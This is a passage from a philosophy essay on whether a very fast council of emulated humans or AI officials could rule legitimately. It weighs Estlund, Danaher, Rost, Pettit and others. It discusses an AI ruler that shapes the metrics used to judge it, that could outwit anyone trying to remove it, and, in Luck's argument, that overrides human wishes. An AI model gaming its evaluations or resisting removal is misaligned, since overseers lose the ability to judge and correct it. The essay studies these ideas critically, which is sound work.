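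Estlund's idea of normative consent could give the council at most a right to be obeyed. If you have often helped a friend and now need help cleaning out your garage, it might be wrong of the friend to refuse to work under your direction. Estlund suggests that the friend must then follow your directions as though he had agreed, since people should not escape an obligation by wrongly refusing it. But Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, limits this idea to authority and excludes coercion and other invasive acts, so you may not drag the friend into the garage. Normative consent therefore cannot explain why the surgeon may cut the patient open, and the council would need some other justification for sending in the police.

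The surgeon seems to be permitted to operate only because the patient cannot answer, waiting would kill her, and almost everybody wants to live. That permission does not cover removing a harmless mole he notices during the operation, which he should leave until she wakes up and can decide for herself. Once she is awake, he has to tell her what he did and why.

Citizens are awake, but they can seem almost unconscious to the council, because a minute's pause in a conversation lasts most of a day for its members. If a dam is about to burst, the council cannot consult the people downstream in time, and the surgeon example supports ordering them to evacuate. Almost everything else a government does is more like the mole example. Citizens could discuss a new inheritance tax for a year without anyone dying because of the delay, so the council may not treat them as unconscious just because waiting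 for them is tedious.

An instrumentalist would say that delay does harm even when nobody dies. If the new tax would lift 50,000 children out of poverty, a year's discussion keeps them poor for another year. Hospitals accept similar harm when they let a competent patient take a week to decide on an operation she plainly needs. But her delay mostly harms herself, while slow citizens would be keeping other people's children poor. Respect for citizens' decisions therefore justifies some delay, though less so as more of the harm falls on people who have no part in the decision.

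### A council that every reasonable person thinks superior

Estlund's requirement works by finding somebody who could reasonably doubt the council. Suppose there is no such person. After many years of excellent government, every reasonable citizen, slow or fast, admits that the council decides better than any parliament would. (How slow citizens could come to know this is a separate problem.)

Estlund's theory then seems to favour the council. He thinks that democratic laws bind people because democracy is better than chance at finding right answers, and better than any other arrangement that all qualified points of view could accept. His model is the jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, because trials are publicly known to be fairly good at separating the guilty from the innocent, and it would be wrong to refuse consent to such a system when the alternative is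 private revenge. If everyone agreed that the council was better than democracy, refusing consent to it would look wrong for the same reason. Estlund acknowledges that a nondemocratic arrangement might in principle meet his requirement. He conjectures that none would, but in this example we suppose that one does.

The question "What makes you boss?" would still be a good one, but Estlund would have supplied most of the answer. The council would have authority because it would be wrong for anyone to refuse to consent to it.

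Landa and Pevnick (2019) separate two objections to epistocracy. The disagreement objection, that people will reasonably dispute who the experts are, disappears in this example. The demographic objection remains. It holds that even undisputed experts may have biases, including unintentional ones, that prevent them from making better decisions. A panel of the country's best doctors might consist entirely of men over sixty and do badly on women's health without noticing. The council's nine members might have much more in common than that, particularly if they were all copies of one person or if one company had trained them all.

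The instrumentalist can reply that judging the council by its results already counts the harm its biases do. If the council still governs better than a parliament after that harm is subtracted, its biases are no reason to prefer the parliament, which has biases of its own. This reply is correct, but it shows only that citizens must agree on the council's actual record, including how it treats each group, rather than on its intelligence or knowledge.

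*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out, following the philosopher Jacques Rancière, that recognising someone's superior judgement already presupposes a kind of equality. Citizens who can tell that the council governs well are competent judges of governments, even if they could not govern as well themselves, just as a diner can judge a meal without being able to cook it. So the better the grounds for everyone's agreement that the council governs well, the stronger the case for letting the same people decide later whether it still does. An instrumentalist should welcome this, because a council that citizens could dismiss when it got worse would probably have better results than one they could not dismiss.

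Citizens could also admit that the council is wiser and still reasonably refuse to live under it permanently. They might want laws they can understand, equal standing with those who make them, or freedom from a power they cannot check. In a later paper, Estlund argues that people who object to being ruled by others for such reasons must still explain why their objection outweighs the benefits of rule by the wise.

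### Desirable, or legitimate?

Another objection does not dispute the council's results but denies that good results can make it legitimate. In *Democratic Legitimacy, Desirability, and Deficit in EU Governance*, de Jongh and Theuns (2017) draw on the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who separated two questions that people often confuse: how a governing body must be set up and authorised to have the right to govern, and what it should do with that right. They argue that good performance answers only the second question, so it makes a government desirable but not legitimate. They call "output legitimacy" an oxymoron, because a law can be perfectly legitimate and still solve its problem very badly.

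They illustrate the mistake with invented scores. Government A gets 6 out of 10 each for participation and procedure and 3 for results, while government B gets 4 each for participation and procedure and 8 for results. With equal weights, A averages 5 and B about 5.3, so a theory that adds these scores up would make B more *democratically* legitimate than A. They find this absurd because A, which holds open elections and follows its own rules, is plainly more democratic.

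The absurdity depends on the word "democratically". An instrumentalist can find nothing strange in saying that B is less democratic but more legitimate. A definition cannot settle the dispute either, because even if legitimacy means the right to rule, the instrumentalist claims that results determine who has that right.

De Jongh and Theuns have a better argument, which does not depend on definitions. People will always disagree about which policies are good, so they need a way of making decisions that even those who dislike the outcome can recognise as binding. Suppose the council closes a port. If its right to close the port depended on the closure being good, dockers who thought it a disaster would see no reason to obey. On Scharpf's account, they are the people who most need a reason.

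Arneson avoids the simplest version of this problem because he judges a system by how it operates over time, not by each act. The dockers could think the closure was a mistake and still accept that the council does well overall. But people disagree about overall records too, as Europeans did about the euro. If half the population thought the council had been a success and half thought it had been a failure, an instrumentalist could say that one side was right, but would have given them no way to decide together whether the council should stay. An election would give them a way to decide, even if they chose badly.

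On this view too, legitimacy depends on more than procedure. De Jongh and Theuns soften Oakeshott's sharp separation between a government's authority and what it does, since it is hard to see why citizens should recognise a government that cannot give them basic physical security. They describe a continuous interplay between the two, in which elections channel arguments about what a government should do. They also note that authorisation matters more as a government's power and activity grow, which makes it harder for a body that passes a thousand acts a day to rely on good results alone.

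Their test has the odd consequence that the council's legitimacy would depend on how it came to power. They argue that José Manuel Barroso was a legitimate President of the European Commission because he took office under the rules of the time, whatever anyone later thought of those rules. A council that took power by seizing the government's computers would therefore be illegitimate however well it governed. Similarly, a court would not give a man someone else's empty house because he had moved in and mended the roof, though Brecht's character might. If a parliament lawfully handed power to the same council on condition that it met published targets, good results would keep it in office, but its right to rule would come from the law that set the targets.

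## Objections from understanding, equality and freedom

Suppose a parliament lawfully hands power to the council, and the council governs well. Slow citizens could still object that they cannot understand how it reaches its decisions, that they cannot see whether it treats them as the equals of fast subjects, or that they live at its mercy, however kind it is.

The strength of each objection depends on who sits on the council. Nine emulated humans who argue in plain language and publish every word would be hard to follow only because they produce so much, but nine superhuman AI officials might also be incomprehensible. Speed alone is therefore enough to cause any problem that both councils share, whereas a problem found only with the AI officials comes from how they think.

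### Danaher's argument

Danaher modelled his argument on Estlund's case against rule by experts, which depends on whether people could accept the grounds on which others rule them. Danaher takes this to mean that people must be able to understand those grounds, and he applies the requirement to governments that rely on algorithms:

1. A legitimate decision-making procedure must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
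2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of government decisions.

Danaher's word for the failure of understanding is "opacity", by which he means incomprehensibility.

Danaher's main illustration is an Amazon warehouse. People used to stock warehouses by putting books with books and lamps with lamps. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, records its barcode and plots a route for the worker who collects an order. The system is apparently far more efficient, and the workers know what it is for, but none of them could find anything without it. Danaher fears that governments will end up in the same position, adopting each system because it is quick and accurate until nobody can follow how governments make decisions.

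The warehouse worker is lost only because there are too many shelves and barcodes to remember. Putting a lamp on an empty shelf is easy to understand. The worry behind Danaher's argument therefore extends to a council that takes too many steps for citizens to follow, even if each step is easy to understand.

Danaher argues that a state that coerces people while respecting them as equals has to let them examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions, though not every detail. Citizens therefore need to know more than roughly how a system works, for example that a tax authority's software picks out the people most likely to be evading tax. He thinks examining the factors behind a decision is difficult because companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, systems that learn from data often cannot show why they produced a result, and each program works with many others, so that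 untangling them would take one person a very long time even if it were possible.

An emulated council could meet Danaher's requirement for any single act. A woman whose benefits the council has cut could read the whole debate in 4.8 hours and dispute every factor in it. But acts rest on earlier acts. Suppose each act relies on ten others, each of those on ten more, and so on for three steps, with no overlap. To trace her case to the end, she would have to read 1,111 transcripts, which would take about 5,300 hours, or nearly two years of eight-hour days. Even if she can understand every transcript, the volume can put the full basis of a single decision out of her reach.

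Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. If nobody can understand a system, reviewers can't either. If only experts can, citizens and courts will have to take their word, and the experts will in effect rule in place of the algorithm. The worry about experts is weaker for an emulated council, because its reviewers need no special training, and anyone who can read could check a reviewer's summary against the page it came from. Reviewers of an AI council would at best be specialists in reading machine reasoning, and most citizens could not tell a good reviewer from a bad one.

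He is also sceptical about giving every citizen an AI assistant. In the human-computer chess teams of the early 2010s, strong players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often. Citizens might likewise get the best results by deferring to their assistants, and would then receive good advice without improving their own understanding.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, so a loss of understanding has to be weighed against the gains from using algorithms. They help understaffed tax offices find evasion, and they might treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious prejudices do, though they can also reproduce those prejudices. He doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, so his considered view is milder than the word "must" in the first step of his argument.

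### Weakening the premise

The natural answer to Danaher is to weaken that first step. Perhaps a lack of understanding only gives us a reason to doubt a government's legitimacy, which the government then has to overcome. Legitimacy would come in degrees, and a council that nobody could follow would need much better results or safeguards than one that people could follow.

Anyone who gives this reply still concedes that the council must justify itself, and that it can't do so merely by pointing out that its reasoning is open to anybody with enough time. A law that people can read only in a library charging £5,000 for admission is public in name only. At £15 an hour, a citizen would pay £72,000 to have someone read one calendar day of the council's record. A trade association might find that worthwhile, but a woman living on benefits could not afford it, although the council's rules on benefits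 affect her far more. So the volume of the record counts against the emulated council on the milder premise too, and most of all for the people with the least money.

A comparison with human officials strengthens the reply more. In a 2010 review of sentencing research, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer found that judges' stated reasons did not reliably indicate what had influenced their sentences. In one study, judges said they weighed many factors in deciding on bail, including the defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation. If we accept such judges, it seems unfair to reject a more accurate system because its reasons are hidden. We also accept an experienced judge's hunches when her record is good.

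This point is sound for courts, where a judge applies laws that other people made and a higher court can hear an appeal. It applies poorly to a council that makes the laws. A bail decision can be judged by whether the defendant turns up for trial, but no later event shows whether a tax was fair.

The finding about judges also counts against the emulated council, since its members might deceive themselves about their motives just as human judges do. Their transcripts would then record what they said and not why they voted. Emulation does allow a test that nobody can carry out on a judge. Citizens could restart a saved copy of a member from the morning before a vote, change one fact, and see whether she still voted the same way. (The copy would presumably be a person too, so the test would raise moral problems of its own.)

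*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy, whether it comes from complexity or trade secrets. But it requires only that the framework of government be public and give reasons that ordinary people can understand. Slow citizens could understand the framework of either council, because they would have written it at their own pace. The article also expects a public authority to connect each outcome to relevant facts and rules in a way that the people affected can follow. An emulated council could do this in a two-page letter, but an AI council could do it only when a short, true explanation existed.

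### Which duties an opaque ruler breaks

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads rulers to violate their duties to the public and the public's rights. If a minister deports a man and refuses to explain why, her silence matters on this account because she owed him reasons and he can't appeal without them.

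Volkov thus concedes Danaher's conclusion for human rulers who hide their reasoning. But algorithms do not seem to be the kind of ruler that has such duties, so the standards we use to judge human governments do not apply to them quite as strongly. Volkov does not conclude that rule by algorithm is legitimate. Most people's intuition is that it isn't, and Volkov thinks philosophers must find new grounds for that intuition.

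This argument would not help emulated officials, because they would presumably owe the public whatever human officials owe it. They could probably meet those duties, though. Publishing 72 million words a day gives a man facing deportation nothing he can use before his flight leaves, but the council would have ample time to write him a clear letter and answer his appeal. If opacity matters only because it leads rulers to break their duties, conscientious officials could mostly solve the problem of volume.

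The AI council is a harder case. A citizen's right to reasons is normally a right against the state, and he keeps it when a minister passes his file to a machine. The minister still owes him an explanation and is at fault for relying on something she cannot explain. But if the AI council is the whole government, there is no minister to owe one. The only people to blame are the voters who set it up and the company that built it, and neither can say why it deported him. Volkov seems right that the familiar objection no longer applies in that case, although many of us would think the man's position had become worse.

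### Comparable minds

Rost traces the problem to an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Rawls, for example, wanted governments to justify their power with reasons that all citizens could assess, a requirement he called public reason. Rost argues that citizens cannot assess a justification they cannot follow, so a ruler whose reasoning exceeds human understanding could not meet this requirement.

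Interpretability tools, which let researchers study the inner workings of an AI system, might one day eliminate opacity, but Rost thinks they would not reduce incomprehensibility. Rost's example of a ruler people can follow is a judge who writes a 200-page opinion. The opinion may be difficult, but a diligent reader can follow it because she and the judge have the same kind of mind.

Opacity can last a long time even when it could be fixed. In 2016, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a secret program that predicted reoffending. The program was a simple statistical model, and later research found that untrained volunteers with little information did as well. The court did not make the program's maker disclose how it worked, and required only that judges receive written warnings about it.

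Each debate in the emulated council would be the equivalent of Rost's long opinion. At 400 words a page, the debate behind one act fills 180 pages, and the council produces a thousand such debates each calendar day. Rost's diligent reader could follow any one of them, so the comparable-minds objection does not apply to emulated officials unless comparability includes speed.

Rost also draws on Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate law has to come from discussion among free and equal citizens. A superhuman AI would fail this test because it is an outsider to human conversation. Emulated officials would speak a human language and remember human lives, but if a slow citizen took ten minutes to reply, the official would experience the wait as a week. The two could exchange letters but could hardly deliberate together. Fast subjects who were emulated humans would not have this problem with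 an emulated council, but they would understand an incomprehensible AI council no better than anyone else.

Rost expects a superhuman governor to be incomprehensible. If it governs better because it can think in ways that humans can't, forcing it to reason in human terms would remove its advantage. That is plausible for some advantages, but the emulated council has an advantage in speed, which doesn't depend on thinking differently from humans. Its members have 2.7 years to consider what a parliament must settle in a day, and all their thoughts could be ordinary human ones. An AI council that had to reason in plain language would lose some of its ability but would still be as fast.

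People can also sometimes check a result without following the reasoning behind it. An AI council might design a railway timetable by a method that nobody understands, and any passenger could confirm that the trains ran more often and met their connections. Public reason requires a justification that citizens can assess, not an account of how the ruler arrived at it. So incomprehensible reasoning violates public reason only where citizens have no justification they can check. The port that closes because a quantity that has no name has crossed a threshold would be such a case.

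Rost considers the objection that his verdict was settled in advance, since a superhuman ruler is bound to fail standards of public reason. He answers that the same standards gave mixed results for central banks, courts and emergency powers. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but the result for a ruler defined as beyond human understanding still follows fairly directly from the definition. His better answer is that the failure is a discovery about the theories, which may need a new account of justification for such rulers. He also accepts that if the reasoning of real systems turns out to be merely opaque, his objection becomes an engineering problem.

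### Seeing that one counts as an equal

Slow citizens could understand everything the council said and still ask whether it counted their interests equally. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011) explains in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* why citizens are entitled to see the answer for themselves. In his view, a society should advance everyone's interests equally, but people disagree about what that involves, so it must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can recognise. He calls this public equality. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *The Constitution of Equality*, the book in which he set out the theory, stresses that ordinary people must be able to see this equality in the institutions they live under. Christiano thinks this requires an equal say in making laws, liberal rights such as freedom of conscience and expression,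 and a minimum income.

The theory does not require citizens to follow what their government does. In *Debate*, an essay on Christiano's book, Estlund points out that people could not inspect a mass of political decisions and agree on whether each had served everyone equally. That is why Christiano looks for equality in the procedure, where anyone can see whether some people have a smaller part than others. So the number of decisions is not an objection in itself, and neither is citizens' inability to understand them. Both councils still have to show that people have an equal part in the process.

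Neither could easily show it. Each slow citizen and each fast subject might have one vote, but between elections only fast subjects could read a bill, write to a member and organise against it before it passed. Equal rules would not help much either. If the council gave everyone one hour to appeal against a tax bill, fast subjects would experience it as six weeks. Slow citizens would see that fast subjects had a much larger part in making the laws, whether the officials were emulated humans or AI.

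The equality objection would be weaker if there were no fast subjects, because all citizens would be equally unable to keep up with the council. Christiano would still want disagreements about law and policy to be settled by robustly democratic decision-making, and a process that produces 1.46 million acts between elections would hardly qualify.

Estlund doubts that unequal power always signals unequal regard. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for people with better judgement, and Britain gave some citizens extra votes for a time. The extra votes could have reflected a belief that educated people had sounder judgement, rather than more important interests, and that their judgement would help to find laws that served everyone equally. Christiano replies that any choice of experts is controversial, and that citizens could reasonably doubt whether those experts would honour their interests.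 Estlund answers that Christiano's argument depends on citizens suspecting the experts of bias, not just doubting that they will succeed.

Choosing officials for their speed avoids part of this dispute, because speed can be measured and has no bearing on whose interests count. But it is more reasonable to suspect these officials of bias than to suspect graduates. Christiano thinks people's ideas of the common good lean towards their own interests, because each person knows mostly her own kind of life. A member for whom an hour's delay feels like six weeks would tend to see delay as a serious harm and to side with fast subjects when slow citizens asked for more time, even if she were not corrupt or aware of her bias. AI officials might have the same bias, or one that nobody had thought to look for.

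Equal votes might also be the wrong measure of equality. Christiano argues that democracy is clearly just in what he calls a common world, where nearly all of each person's basic interests are tied to everyone else's, so that people have roughly equal stakes in how society develops. Slow citizens and fast subjects have unequal stakes in most laws. A rent rule that lasts one calendar year would govern a fast subject for her whole working life and a slow citizen for a single lease. A rule about the climate in fifty years would affect the slow citizen's old age, but would take effect about 50,000 subjective years after the fast subject retired.

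Christiano leaves room for unelected officials. An elected assembly loses its authority over a decision that plainly violates public equality, even if the decision only bars one innocent citizen from one or two elections. A court may strike the decision down if courts reliably catch such violations and leave other laws alone. He thinks something is still lost, because it would have been better for the assembly to decide properly. On this view a fast body could perhaps protect everyone's vote and basic rights, but it could not claim to make the rest of the law.

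### A kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without being subject to the other's control, even if it never interferes. On this view, a horse whose good-natured rider lets it wander wherever it likes is still not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment.

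*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) examines Robert Sparrow's use of this idea against superhuman AI. Sparrow argues that even a friendly superhuman AI would dominate us. If it interfered only for our own good, it would be a benevolent dictator. If it consulted us first, it would still be stronger than we are, so we would lack the final check on any government, which is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which free people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or the need to flatter. Sparrow thinks we would fail this test with a superhuman AI and would be more like its pets.

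The argument works almost as well against emulated officials, although they are no cleverer than their citizens. Suppose slow citizens dislike a law and call a general strike for the following Monday. The council has 19 years of its own time to prepare. It could draft an answer to every leaflet, find the organisers' disagreements and offer each faction something different, all without breaking the law or hiding any of its deliberations. The citizens could read the plan, but they would first have to find it among the 500 million words published that week.

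Understanding a governing body would not by itself make citizens free. A tenant who knows why her landlord might evict her is still at his mercy if he may evict her whenever he likes. An AI that citizens could not understand, but that needed their approval for each step, would dominate them much less than nine familiar humans whom nobody could stop. But citizens need some understanding to know when to use their control. Rost stresses that a formal right to override a ruler is worth little if nobody can judge when the ruler has gone wrong.

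Rost also thinks a superhuman AI raises a problem that Pettit's theory was never meant to solve. When an ordinary institution dominates people, the remedy is to change its mandate, its officials or its overseers. If the domination comes from a gap in ability, none of these changes removes it. With emulated officials, it comes from a gap in speed. As long as citizens kept control of the hardware, they could reduce that gap by running the officials on slower machines.

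If that control let slow citizens switch off the computers on which fast subjects also lived, they would hold uncontrolled power over millions of people. On Pettit's view, they would dominate those subjects however gently they behaved. The switch would therefore have to affect only the nine officials. Fast subjects would also need a share in deciding when to use it, because Pettit holds that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally.

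Luck accepts that a friendly superhuman AI would dominate us but denies that this must be bad. If domination were always bad, Luck argues, we should hope that God does not exist, since a perfectly good God could also interfere in our choices without our control. Luck then imagines a future humanity that grows decadent and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. A friendly AI would stop this only if it could oppose human wishes. Luck thinks the future in which the AI intervenes is better, although people in it are less free, and concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with a ruler who interferes only when it is right to do so. Parents already dominate their children, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that they should do so as little as good care allows.

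The example justifies interference that stops people from committing an atrocity against others. It might justify a council strong enough to prevent slow citizens from shutting down the fast subjects, but it does not support a council that decides the slow citizens' pensions. The comparison with parents is weaker still, because slow citizens, unlike children, would never catch up. Luck does not claim that adults are like children, and is not confident that a superhuman AI would be the right kind of ruler.

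This defence suits an AI council better than an emulated one. Pettit himself wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could run a state without arbitrary power, since human officials are so easily tempted. Emulated officials would face the same temptations, and would have centuries to give in to them. We know enough about people to be sure that nine of them are not the right kind of master. An AI's behaviour is much harder to predict, and if we could not understand the AI, its explanations would not settle whether it was the right kind.

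### Slowing the council down

Speed causes some of these objections and only aggravates others, and we can tell which by imagining both councils at a lower speed. At ten times human speed, an emulated council would publish 720,000 words a day, which six people could read between them in a working day, and a strike called a week ahead would give it 70 days of its own time to respond. At ordinary speed it would be nine people in a room, and one reporter could follow them, so Danaher's objection would disappear. Slow citizens could write to members before a vote, so Christiano would not object to their part in the process as long as they had equal votes. Pettit would ask only whether citizens control the council, as he would of any government.

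The AI council would gain less from slowing down, because neither Rost's objection nor Sparrow's depends on speed. At ordinary speed, its critics would have time to organise, and a human court could hear a case before the next thousand acts. But its officials could still close a port for a reason no citizen could grasp, and they might still outwit anyone who tried to remove them.

Slowing either council would also shift the burden to the fast subjects, who would again wait a thousand subjective years for a bill that takes a calendar year, and a week for an official to spend ten minutes on a letter. They would then have Christiano's complaint against the slow citizens, and it would be just as visible.

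## How slow citizens could know that the results are good

Slowing a council down would make it easier to watch but would not show whether it governed well. Anyone who defends the council's right to rule by its results has to show that those results are good, in a way that slow citizens can check. Arneson's test compares governments, so showing that life is pleasant under the council is not enough. Citizens need a standard for what counts as better, a measurement of how far the council has met it, and some idea of what would have happened under another government.

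### What an argument from results needs

Citizens have to set the standard before the results come in. Suppose a country publishes 100 figures about itself, each as likely to improve as to worsen in a given year no matter who governs. About 50 will improve, and a council that could choose its standard afterwards could cite those as evidence that it had governed well.

Citizens also need a standard precise enough to judge the results by. Placani (2021) argues in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that people may be unable to settle whether an authority has helped them act on better reasons, because it is vague what would count as an improvement. If the council halved hospital waiting times by replacing most nurses with machines, patients could agree on every fact and still not know whether care had improved.

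Even a precise standard needs a measurement that tracks it, and measurements can go wrong without anyone cheating. Suppose citizens define poverty as an income below 60 per cent of the median. If the median is £30,000, the line is £18,000 and a woman on £17,000 counts as poor. If a recession cuts the median to £28,000, the line falls to £16,800 and she no longer counts as poor, although her income has not changed.

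Lastly, citizens need to compare the council's results with what another form of government would have achieved. If child poverty falls from 20 to 15 per cent in the council's first two years, the published figures will show progress. But if it would have fallen to 12 per cent under a parliament, the council has left 3 per cent of children in poverty unnecessarily.

### 730,000 acts later

Delay makes the comparison much harder. Suppose the council changes how schools teach reading, and the effect on test scores appears after two years. At 1,000 acts a day, the council has by then passed 730,000 more acts. If scores have risen, the cause may be the new method or a later act on class sizes, school meals or parents' working hours.

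Most of those acts would have nothing to do with schools. The number that could confuse the verdict is roughly

acts per day × delay in days × share of acts on the same subject.

If one act in 1,000 affects reading, there are 1,000 × 730 × 0.001 = 730 rival explanations. If a rule against payment fraud shows its effect within an hour, and one act in 100 concerns fraud, there are 1,000 × 1/24 × 0.01, or about 0.4. Citizens could usually tell whether the fraud rule had worked, but they could almost never tell whether the reading rule had.

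Statistics would help only if the council cooperated. In a country with twenty regions, analysts could use the twenty average scores to separate at most nineteen effects from the starting level, far fewer than 730. The council could try each rule in a different random selection of schools, which would give analysts thousands of results, but most of the effects would probably be too small to detect.

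So no single slow-acting law would get the credit or the blame. Citizens could still judge the council on all 730,000 acts together, but they would need to know how the country would have fared without them.

### Rost's regress

Rost doubts that people could make this judgement about a ruler far more capable than they are. The argument forms a regress:

1. A government that claims legitimacy because of its results needs people who can evaluate those results independently.
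2. They cannot do so without adequate measures.
3. To judge whether the measures are adequate, they would need the very abilities that only the ruler has.

Rost's reason for the third step is that a superhuman ruler may be the only one that understands how the measures relate to the values behind them. People might ask it whether their poverty statistics were sound, but could not check its answer.

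Rost adds that such a ruler could anticipate the figures people will use to assess it, and shape them. If citizens watch the average wait for an operation, a council could cut it from 20 weeks to 10 by tightening the rules on who may join the queue. If human overseers took a month to notice and close that loophole, the council would have had 83 years of its own time to find others. It would not need to intend deception, because officials who reward their staff for shorter waits tend to find such methods.

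The regress argument is weaker for emulated officials, whose main advantage is having more time to think. A team of ordinary statisticians could work out whether a measure was sound, but the council could probably change the conditions before the team reported its findings.

The third step is stronger when applied to a superhuman AI council, but it is still overstated. People who hold a value have some authority to judge whether a number captures it. Parents whose children pass every reading test but cannot read a letter know, without any theory of measurement, that something is wrong with the test. But people cannot predict which measures will stop working under untried policies, and they may notice some losses very late, such as a slow decline in their ability to run things for themselves. Rost's argument is most convincing for losses of that kind.

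### What Raz asks of the governed

Rost's hopes for Raz's account of authority depend on whether citizens can judge the ruler's record for themselves. On Rost's reading, they must compare that record with a credible account of what would otherwise have happened.

Raz's own requirement is broader. In the passage Placani quotes, Raz holds that a person or body can be an authority only if its subjects can know that it meets his conditions for authority. If they cannot form trustworthy beliefs about that, he writes, their belief in its authority is "haphazard". He does not mention a track record there, so other reliable evidence would presumably do.

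Raz's article, also published in Spanish as *El problema de la autoridad*, gives the example of medicine safety laws. He can trust experts whose advice shows that they know better than he does what is dangerous. But the law might serve the drug companies instead of their customers, and then it could lack authority over him. To find out which kind of law he lives under, he could study past decisions, check who pays the regulators, or check whether they rely on proper trials.

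Slow citizens could likewise learn something from audits of the council's procedure before it had produced any results. But Raz's main condition compares the citizen's own way of acting with the authority's, and an honest procedure does not prove that the council's decisions are better than hers would have been. Rost therefore reads a little too much into Raz, but is right that citizens need evidence for a comparison.

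Placani thinks meeting Raz's conditions gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, which is weaker than a reason to believe that it is. She illustrates the difference between belief and acceptance with an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone may believe that a very tall ladder is stable and still not rely on it until she has checked, because so much depends on it. Slow citizens might similarly think that the council probably governs well, and still be right to refuse it power over conscription until they have tested it on something smaller.

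A defender could also deny that legitimacy has to be knowable. Brinkmann, in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, argues that people of average ability cannot always find out whether a use of power is legitimate, because injustice can make it illegitimate and some injustice is impossible for them to detect. If so, Rost's regress proves only that citizens could not tell whether the council has the right to rule, not that it lacks that right.

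This reply does little to help the council, because by the same argument an injustice that nobody can see could make it illegitimate. It also gives the citizen no reason to obey an order that looks wrong to her, and the question of legitimacy arose because she needs one.

### Hunger, safety and prices

The simplest answer to the regress is that people can see some results for themselves. They know whether they ate yesterday, whether their street feels safe and what bread costs. A council could hardly persuade hungry people that they were full, even if it spent years preparing its argument.

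Human interviewers could collect such facts without help from the council. If they asked 1,000 randomly chosen people each year whether they had skipped meals for lack of money, they would easily detect a rise from 10 to 15 per cent. They would miss a rise of half a percentage point, which in a country of 60 million is 300,000 people.

Citizens could therefore recognize famine, terror or a collapsing currency from broad facts, and a council that caused any of these would immediately lose its claim to rule on the basis of results. Broad facts are much less useful for choosing between a good council and a good parliament, because the difference might be too small to feel. Citizens also cannot use them to detect harm that has yet to arrive, such as the harm from unsafe debts or an unmaintained dam. People may also see a result without knowing its cause, as in the euro crisis, and Rost expects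 a superhuman ruler to make this problem worse.

### Leaving some regions out

Citizens could find out whether the council caused the results by not letting it govern the whole country. Suppose they sort twenty regions into ten pairs, so that the two regions in each pair have similar incomes, ages and industries. A public coin toss then puts one region of each pair under the council and leaves the other under its old government. After two years, human interviewers compare the regions on measures that everybody agreed on beforehand.

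If the council made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss. The chance that the council's region came out ahead in at least nine of the ten pairs would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent. Citizens can check that sum by hand. They do not have to understand any of the 730,000 acts, or work out which one produced the result, because the trial compares whole governments.

This is probably the best reply to Rost, since it supplies the missing comparison with ordinary tools. Its most serious weakness is that regions affect one another. Suppose each region suffers 100 frauds a week, and the council's rules drive 40 of its own frauds across the border into the paired region, leaving 60 in the council's region and 140 in its neighbour. The council appears to have cut fraud by more than half compared with its neighbour, but the two regions still suffer 200 frauds a week in total.

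The council would also know which regions were in the trial. It could spend more on the regions it governed or draw the best doctors away from the others, so citizens would have to fix the budgets of both groups in advance. Some policies cannot differ between regions, including interest rates in a shared currency and treaties with other countries.

The two-year trial would also usually fail to reveal a higher risk of rare disasters. If the council raised the yearly risk of a catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 100, there would still be a 98 per cent chance of none occurring during the trial.

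The council would also be 2,000 subjective years older by the end of the trial and might have changed beyond recognition, so the verdict might no longer apply to it. Fast subjects in the regions left out would have waited just as long for a government that worked at their speed, and if the council governed well, everyone in those regions would have missed the benefits. Citizens could reduce this harm by testing one power at a time. If every region, or every country, adopted a fast council at once, citizens would permanently lose their comparison group.

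### Rival forecasts

Other AI systems could scrutinise decisions for citizens who can't do so themselves. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in *Rational Opacity*, an essay for the United Nations University, that AI powerful enough to make consequential decisions is also powerful enough to scrutinise them. But citizens would then have to know whether to believe the AI systems doing the checking.

Forecasts give slow citizens a way to find out whether the results are good. Before an act takes effect, several rival systems could each publish the probability that, for example, a hospital's death rate will fall within six months. After six months, anyone can score each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the rate fell and 0 if it didn't. If the rate fell, a system that had forecast 80 per cent scores 0.04, and one that had forecast 30 per cent scores 0.49.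 A lower score is better, and a schoolchild could calculate it without knowing how either system reasons.

However, people can score a forecast only against what happened. Each system could also forecast the death rate without the act, which is the forecast citizens need, but no one could check it once the act was in force. If a lottery suspended ten of each day's thousand acts, people could score the "without" forecasts on those ten and the "with" forecasts on the other 990. Forecasters would not know beforehand which of their two numbers would be scored, so they would have reason to take care over both. A year would yield 3,650 suspended acts, which is plenty for ranking the forecasters.

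The lottery would work only for acts that stand alone, like a grant to one hospital. Suspending a definition that fifty other acts relied on would disrupt all of them. The forecasts are also scored against published figures, so even a perfect forecast of the hospital's recorded death rate would not reveal that the hospital had started sending its dying patients home.

Citizens would learn less from the council's forecasts than from its rivals'. A body with power over wages, taxes and benefits could predict 5 per cent unemployment and then adjust all three until the prediction came true. That would show that it could control unemployment, but citizens would still not know whether 5 per cent was better than what they would otherwise have had.

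### Proofs that nobody has to follow

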